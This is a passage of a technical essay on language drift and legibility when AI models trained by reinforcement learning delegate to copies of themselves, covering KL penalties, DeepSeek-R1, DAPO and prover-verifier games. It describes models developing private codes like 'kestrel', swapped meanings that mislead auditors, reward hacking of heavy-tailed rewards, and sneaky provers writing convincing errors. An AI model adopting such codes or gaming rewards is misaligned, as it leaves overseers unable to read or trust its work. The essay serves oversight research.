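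When the networks were rewarded only for the German, the English score fell by more than half even though the German improved. One message about a man in a black jacket looking at a table began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", but the second network still produced the German for "an older man". Another pair of networks came to use "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 test examples where the human English had "child". No training example had linked the two words, so the pair must have developed this meaning together.

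The fluency reward came from a separate language model trained on English text, and was proportional to the log-probability that this model gave the message. It resembles a KL penalty but isn't quite the same. If $\pi$ is the first network's distribution over messages and $p$ the language model's, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}[\ln p(m)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p) - H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the messages are. The reward therefore pulls towards the language model and also discourages variety. This may help explain why the network overused common tokens such as quotation marks, although the researchers also gave it a separate reward for variety.

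The language model also scored each message without access to the French. "A punk sitting on a rock" is reasonable English, so a fluency reward would do little to discourage it, and Lee and colleagues still saw some invented meanings with this reward in place. A KL penalty towards the original translator, which the experiment did not include, would have taken the French into account. That translator would almost never have translated *enfant* as "punk", so the penalty for doing so would have been high.

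To tie the messages to their meaning, the researchers added a reward based on how well a third network could match the message to a photograph of the scene. With this reward, they no longer saw invented meanings of the "punk" kind. It raised the English score by about 2 points. Scores varied by 1 or 2 points between runs, though a statistical test on individual sentences also found a difference. The choice of language model mattered more. One trained on image captions, which resemble the test sentences, raised the English score to 25.05 without the photograph reward. A reference model seems to work better when it is trained on the kind of text the agents need to write.

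In the picture game described earlier, Lazaridou and colleagues used a KL penalty on a speaker that trained together with its listener. Training on reward had made the speaker harder for people to understand, and the penalty recovered somewhat less than half of that loss.

### Delegation has no human partner

The Diplomacy results are the most impressive of these, but they transfer least directly to a model that delegates to its own copies. Diplodocus earned points by working with players who followed human conventions, so the reward and the penalty both favored those conventions. A request between copies can succeed even if no person could follow it. BRBot's score suggests that much of the benefit in Diplomacy came from having human-like partners, and a model working with its copies would not get that part of the benefit.

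The tie-breaking effect should carry over better. No people took part in training the *Hanabi* agents. The two conventions earned nearly the same reward, and the language model determined which one emerged. The same could happen when "split by office" and an opaque split both give the right total. *Hanabi* is an easier case, however, because a player can choose only from a short list of hints. A delegating model can make small changes to its wording, some of which may raise its reward.

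When both sides of a conversation learn and reward is not neutral, as in the translation and picture experiments, a penalty for departing from human language reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. Self-delegation looks more like these experiments than like Diplomacy. But the penalties were mild compared with what a trainer could choose, and the networks had a far weaker command of language than current models, so the amount of drift that remained is a poor guide to how much current models would drift.

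Recent delegation experiments don't fill this gap, because some researchers seem to have used no penalty and others didn't name their reference model. A direct test would be to train the same delegating model with several penalty strengths and ask people to carry out the resulting requests.

Trainers could also restore some of the missing pressure by changing which models read the requests. Diplodocus trained with a mixture of players, only some of them close to human habits. A delegating model could similarly send most requests to its current copies and the rest to the starting policy. This would partly reproduce the setup for Kimi K2.5, which used frozen subagents. In the earlier example, training raises the copies' understanding of "LDN" from 70% to 95%. If a quarter of requests go to the starting policy, which stays at 70%, "LDN" succeeds in about 89% of cases and "London total" in 95%.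 The shorter form would then lose reward because the starting policy understands it less often, even though the current copies have learned to read it.

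## What a KL penalty leaves unprotected and what it costs

Penalties for moving away from a human reference reduced drift in games and translation, but a weak penalty can fail to keep a model's output readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used RL to train a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. They rewarded correct answers and applied a small KL penalty towards the pre-RL model. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those from before RL.

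Kirchner and colleagues took their KL coefficient from ChatGPT's default training settings and don't give its value. A stronger penalty might have kept the text readable, but some changes in meaning would incur little penalty even at a much higher coefficient.

### Probable words with the wrong meaning

Suppose customers later received refunds for some of the London payments in the ledger. A parent's request to a subagent can specify the total "including refunds" or "excluding refunds". During training, the two phrases could swap meanings, so that the parent writes "including refunds" when the task requires leaving them out, and the subagent leaves them out. The total would be correct, but an auditor who read the request would wrongly believe that it included refunds.

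The starting policy sometimes makes such slips. If it writes the wrong word 5% of the time and misreads the right one 5% of the time, each half of the swap adds $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9 nats, to the KL divergence compared with normal use. The whole swap adds 5.9 nats, which at a KL coefficient of 0.01 is a penalty of 0.059 in reward.

Suppose the model only becomes more formal. A long request may have 20 places where it could choose a formal wording, each with a starting probability of 0.2. Always choosing the formal wording incurs a penalty of $20 \ln 5$, or about 32 nats. The swap's penalty is less than a fifth of that, even though the swap would completely mislead an auditor and no reader would mind the added formality. The swap's penalty would be larger if the subagent wrote out its working, because every line that wrongly left out a refund would also be improbable.

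### What the reference model fails to rule out

The effectiveness of a KL penalty also depends on how well the reference model represents what people would write. Suppose a firm's staff would never write "kestrel" for the London payments, but the starting policy does so once in a million requests. A trained model that does the same has a KL divergence of zero from the starting policy and an infinite divergence from the staff. Pretraining does little to prevent this, because it penalises a model heavily for ruling out things people write but hardly at all for giving a small probability to things they never write.

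Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that RL could exploit this even if the reference were an ideal imitator of people.

1. The ideal imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. Take any of these programs and add an instruction to maximise reward once some new event occurs, such as the first ledger with a thousand offices.
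3. Until the event occurs, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so the training data can't distinguish them.
4. If the addition takes $\Delta$ bits of code, the altered program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour about that much probability.
5. An RL agent can adopt the behaviour for a total KL cost of about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, however long it continues.

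More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event not yet in it takes more code to describe, but the length of that code grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

Nobody can build this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an ordinary language model. One copy played a student, and an RL agent playing the teacher earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty on each token but couldn't find a workable coefficient. A small penalty didn't stop the agent from using a high-reward strategy once it had found one, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They then switched to a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

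With 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward program scored its empty replies as neutral, or 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several silences, the reference model also assigned high probability to silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

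A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent probably diverged more from real people than from the reference model of them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, even though the average penalty per token was lower. They therefore advise trainers to watch total divergence rather than divergence per token.

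A delegating model can make the same saving. In the question-sorting example from the Recursive Language Model experiments, the root wrote one request and a program sent it to 319 subagents. A KL penalty on the root's text would apply only once, however many subagents read it. But a private code is harder to adopt than silence, because a teacher can stop talking on its own, while a code word such as "kestrel" earns no reward until the subagents have learned to read it. A more likely counterpart to the teacher's silence is a generic request such as "do the task below", which is simple, already fairly probable under the pretrained model, and easy to repeat.

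Cohen and colleagues also propose a remedy. Several models of human behaviour may fit the data about equally well, so their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put a phrase at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.00001, the imitator uses 0.00001. If one of the models is correct, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. No one knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model, though a group of separately trained reference models might approximate it.

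They still prefer KL divergence to at least one alternative, total variation distance, which measures the difference between two policies' probabilities without taking logarithms. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

### When extreme rewards are too common

The second theoretical objection concerns errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error, and considers the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

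An agent can then raise its average reward by seeking rare, enormous errors, while barely increasing the KL divergence. Suppose the average reward is zero and the starting policy has a heavy tail, earning more than $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Training raises the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds at least 1 to the average reward and about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. Getting the same gain from rewards above a million adds only about 0.00003 nats. If the tail instead fell off as $e^{-t}$, the first change would add about 1 nat.

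Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while being no more useful than it. If usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, usefulness grows without limit as the penalty is weakened. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the two are independent in practice.

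The scores from the two reward models tested mostly looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found that the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 avoids this problem because no attempt can earn more than 1. The risk returns if trainers add a bonus with no upper limit. RAO's rejected bonus for each successful subagent was somewhat like this. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounded rewards to prevent the failure, but warn that a bound can distort the goal when the true stakes are very uneven, as in stock trading.

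### When the reference moves

Resetting the reference during training gives up much of the protection that a fixed reference offers against slow drift.

Suppose the starting odds are 200,000 to 1 in favour of the clear request over the shorthand "kestrel", the shorthand earns 0.05 more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With a fixed reference, the best possible policy multiplies the shorthand's odds by $e^{0.05/0.1}$, or about 1.65. The clear request is still ahead by about 121,000 to 1, and more training doesn't change this.

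Now suppose the trainers replace the reference with the latest model after each round, and each round reaches its optimum. The next round multiplies the new odds by 1.65 again. After $n$ rounds,

$$\pi_n(d) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,\pi_0(d)\,e^{nR(d)/\beta}.$$

| Rounds | Odds with a fixed reference | Odds with a reset after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121,000 to 1 for the clear request | 121,000 to 1 for the clear request |
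| 10 | the same | 1,350 to 1 for the clear request |
| 20 | the same | 9 to 1 for the clear request |
| 25 | the same | 1.3 to 1 for the shorthand |

In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian terms, each reset makes the last posterior the new prior and then counts the same evidence again.

A developer who watched only the divergence from the current reference would notice very little. Counting just these two messages, that divergence never exceeds about 0.03 nats in any round, but by round 25 the model is 6.3 nats from the original policy. Developers can detect this drift by keeping a copy of the original model and measuring the divergence from it, even if the penalty uses a different reference.

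When two requests earn exactly the same reward, the multiplier is 1, so in theory resetting the reference has no effect. But if one request becomes slightly more common by chance during training, a fixed reference would pull the odds back, while resetting the reference would make the new odds the baseline.

### What published recipes do

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on R1 and R1-Zero, describes a reference that moves in this way. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models to reason at length, drops the KL penalty entirely. *UloRL* (2025), a method for even longer outputs, also drops it.

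| Training recipe | KL coefficient | Reference model | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, both models | 0.001 | Latest model, replaced every 400 steps | Long training moves the model far from its start, and an updated reference balances exploration with stability |
| *DAPO* | None | None | Training on long reasoning can move the model far from its start, so the restriction is unnecessary |
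| *UloRL* | None | None | Follows DAPO |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Small, value not given | Model before RL | Default from ChatGPT's training |

The delegation experiments are just as varied, from no listed penalty for RAO to a coefficient of 0.01 for HiPER and STAC.

DAPO's reason for removing the KL penalty is that training doesn't need it for accuracy. The model can move far from its starting point and still solve problems, but that doesn't show whether people can read what it writes. The paper also doesn't measure how much the penalty would have reduced accuracy. It breaks down the rise from 30% to 50% on a mathematics competition into the contributions of five techniques, and removing the penalty isn't one of them.

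Trainers who drop the penalty usually still clip their updates, so they stop increasing a token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction in one step. Clipping slows drift but doesn't limit the total, because each step starts from the previous model. With the common limit of 20%, a token's probability could go from one in a million to one in two in about 72 steps. DAPO raised the limit to 28% to help unlikely tokens become more common, which shortens this to about 54 steps. The higher limit encourages variety in the model's attempts, but it would also speed up the adoption of a private word that earned reward.

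DAPO did include one change that may help readability. Its developers noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. Standard GRPO weights every answer equally, so each token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. They weighted every token equally instead, which made training discourage bad patterns in long answers more strongly.

Resetting the reference probably made less difference in R1's training than the 26 rounds suggest. At a coefficient of 0.001, even a fixed reference would have given the wording little protection, and DeepSeek's scaling of rewards within each group of answers weakened that protection further. Resets matter more when the coefficient is large enough for a fixed reference to protect the wording.

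### Where the penalty is expensive

When rewards are 0 or 1, the penalty's cost depends on how often the starting model already succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $s$, the best policy under the penalty succeeds with probability

$$\frac{s\,e^{1/\beta}}{s\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - s}.$$

| Success before RL | Best policy, $\beta = 0.2$ | Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | Best policy, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
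| 1 in 10 | 94% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

A penalty that is harmless on an easy task can therefore make a very hard one impossible to learn. This is a problem because models seem most likely to drift on tasks they can only just learn. But at $\beta = 0.05$ the best policy solves nearly everything in the table, and "kestrel" would still need an extra reward of 0.61 to do equally well. By this calculation, trainers could get both accuracy and protection against drift.

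Real training loses more reward to the penalty, partly because it changes how the model writes throughout an answer as well as selecting from the starting model's successful texts. The small penalties add up. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. At $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty would be 5, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. DeepSeek gives a related reason for putting the penalty directly in GRPO's loss. Subtracting it from the reward at every token penalises the accumulated divergence, which may discourage long answers, and R1-Zero's answers became much longer as it improved.

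Requests to subagents are usually far shorter than the reasoning that precedes them. Trainers could apply a strong penalty to the requests and a weak one, or none, to the rest. A 30-token request with the same average divergence would add a penalty of only 0.015. But the reference model calculates the probability of a request given everything the parent has already written. If the parent's unpenalised reasoning included "call the London payments kestrel", "kestrel" would be quite probable in the request, and the penalty on it would almost disappear. The subagent would never see that definition, so trainers would need to score each request without the parent's private reasoning.

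### DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language

R1-Zero's accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the starting model, which had learned from text in several languages. If that is right, even a strong KL penalty for diverging from that model might have preserved the language mixing.

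For R1, DeepSeek changed both the starting point and the reward. The team collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, and people rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then used these as examples to rewrite many more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of such texts before RL. During RL it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

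$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

DeepSeek rewarded each chain of thought for the fraction of its words in the task's language, so a 100-word chain with 90 English words would earn 0.9 on an English task. DeepSeek reports that this reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning more readable. Cross-lingual Collapse reports the same trade-off in its Ukrainian runs. Sullivan and Koller consider DeepSeek's result consistent with their theorem that capping drift limits reward, though the loss was much milder than the theorem might suggest.

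The language reward checks whether words are English, so "kestrel" earns full marks, and so does a string of unrelated English words. Jose's tests of the released R1 still found long illegible passages. The fine-tuning may have improved the style more than the substance. DeepSeek warns that the first-person tone it gave R1's reasoning could lead users to trust the model too much, since the tone reflects its engineers' choices and doesn't show that the model reasons like a person.

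### Rewarding text that a weaker reader can check

Kirchner and colleagues found a more direct way to keep solutions readable than a penalty on wording. In each round of training, they rewarded a large model, the prover, for solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge correctly.

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
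2. The prover receives a problem and a role, helpful or sneaky. The helpful role calls for a correct solution and the sneaky role for an incorrect one, and both should convince the verifier.
3. If a solution's score is above the average for its group, the prover gains the difference when the solution fits its role and loses it when it doesn't. If the score is at or below average, the reward is −1.
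4. The sneaky solutions join the training data for the next verifier, which becomes harder to fool.

If a helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, it earns 0.8, while an incorrect solution with the same score earns −0.8. A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier earns −1, so the prover can't succeed with correct solutions that the verifier, a smaller model, can't follow.

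By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could before RL, and the prover solved substantially more problems. It solved fewer than the prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness, a loss they call a legibility tax. They trained both provers with the same small KL coefficient, so the improvement in readability did not come from a stronger penalty.

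This training should produce more than a pleasant style because it includes sneaky solutions. A prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier could learn to write errors that look right. Kirchner and colleagues tried that simpler reward and found no significant improvement in how accurately people judged the solutions, though the comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws.

Some researchers suspect the legibility tax could be reduced by letting one model reason without a readability constraint and having a second turn the result into a readable explanation. For a mathematics problem, that explanation might not match the reasoning that produced the answer. This is less of a worry for delegation, because trainers could make the second model's rewritten request the only message the subagent receives.

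Trainers could also apply the verifier idea to delegation by having a smaller model do some of the subtasks. The parent would earn the full reward only if the final answer was still correct. Like training with a frozen subagent, this rewards successful communication, but a smaller model should be worse at understanding terse or unusual text.

| Change to a request | Strong KL penalty | Language reward | Smaller reader |
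|---|---|---|---|
| "Kestrel" replaces "the London payments" | Strongly discourages | No effect | Strongly discourages |
| "Including refunds" comes to mean "excluding refunds" | Weakly discourages | No effect | Strongly discourages |
| The wording becomes more formal | Strongly discourages | No effect | Little effect |
| A clear request switches from English to Chinese | Strongly discourages | Strongly discourages | Little effect if the reader knows both |

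As the last row shows, a small language model may understand things that a particular auditor doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well legibility to a small model carried over to people, but they tested this only on one set of easy mathematics problems with known answers, where solutions have a fairly standard form. A delegated subtask often has no answer key. Even when the final answer has one, a failure could come from the smaller model's lack of skill rather than an unclear request. That would push the parent towards easy subtasks, which may not be the best way to divide the work.

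The size of the reader, here the verifier, also matters. The method worked when the verifier was pretrained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the two had equal compute, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say that poor settings could explain both failures. When a model delegates to copies of itself, the reader is always the same size as the writer.
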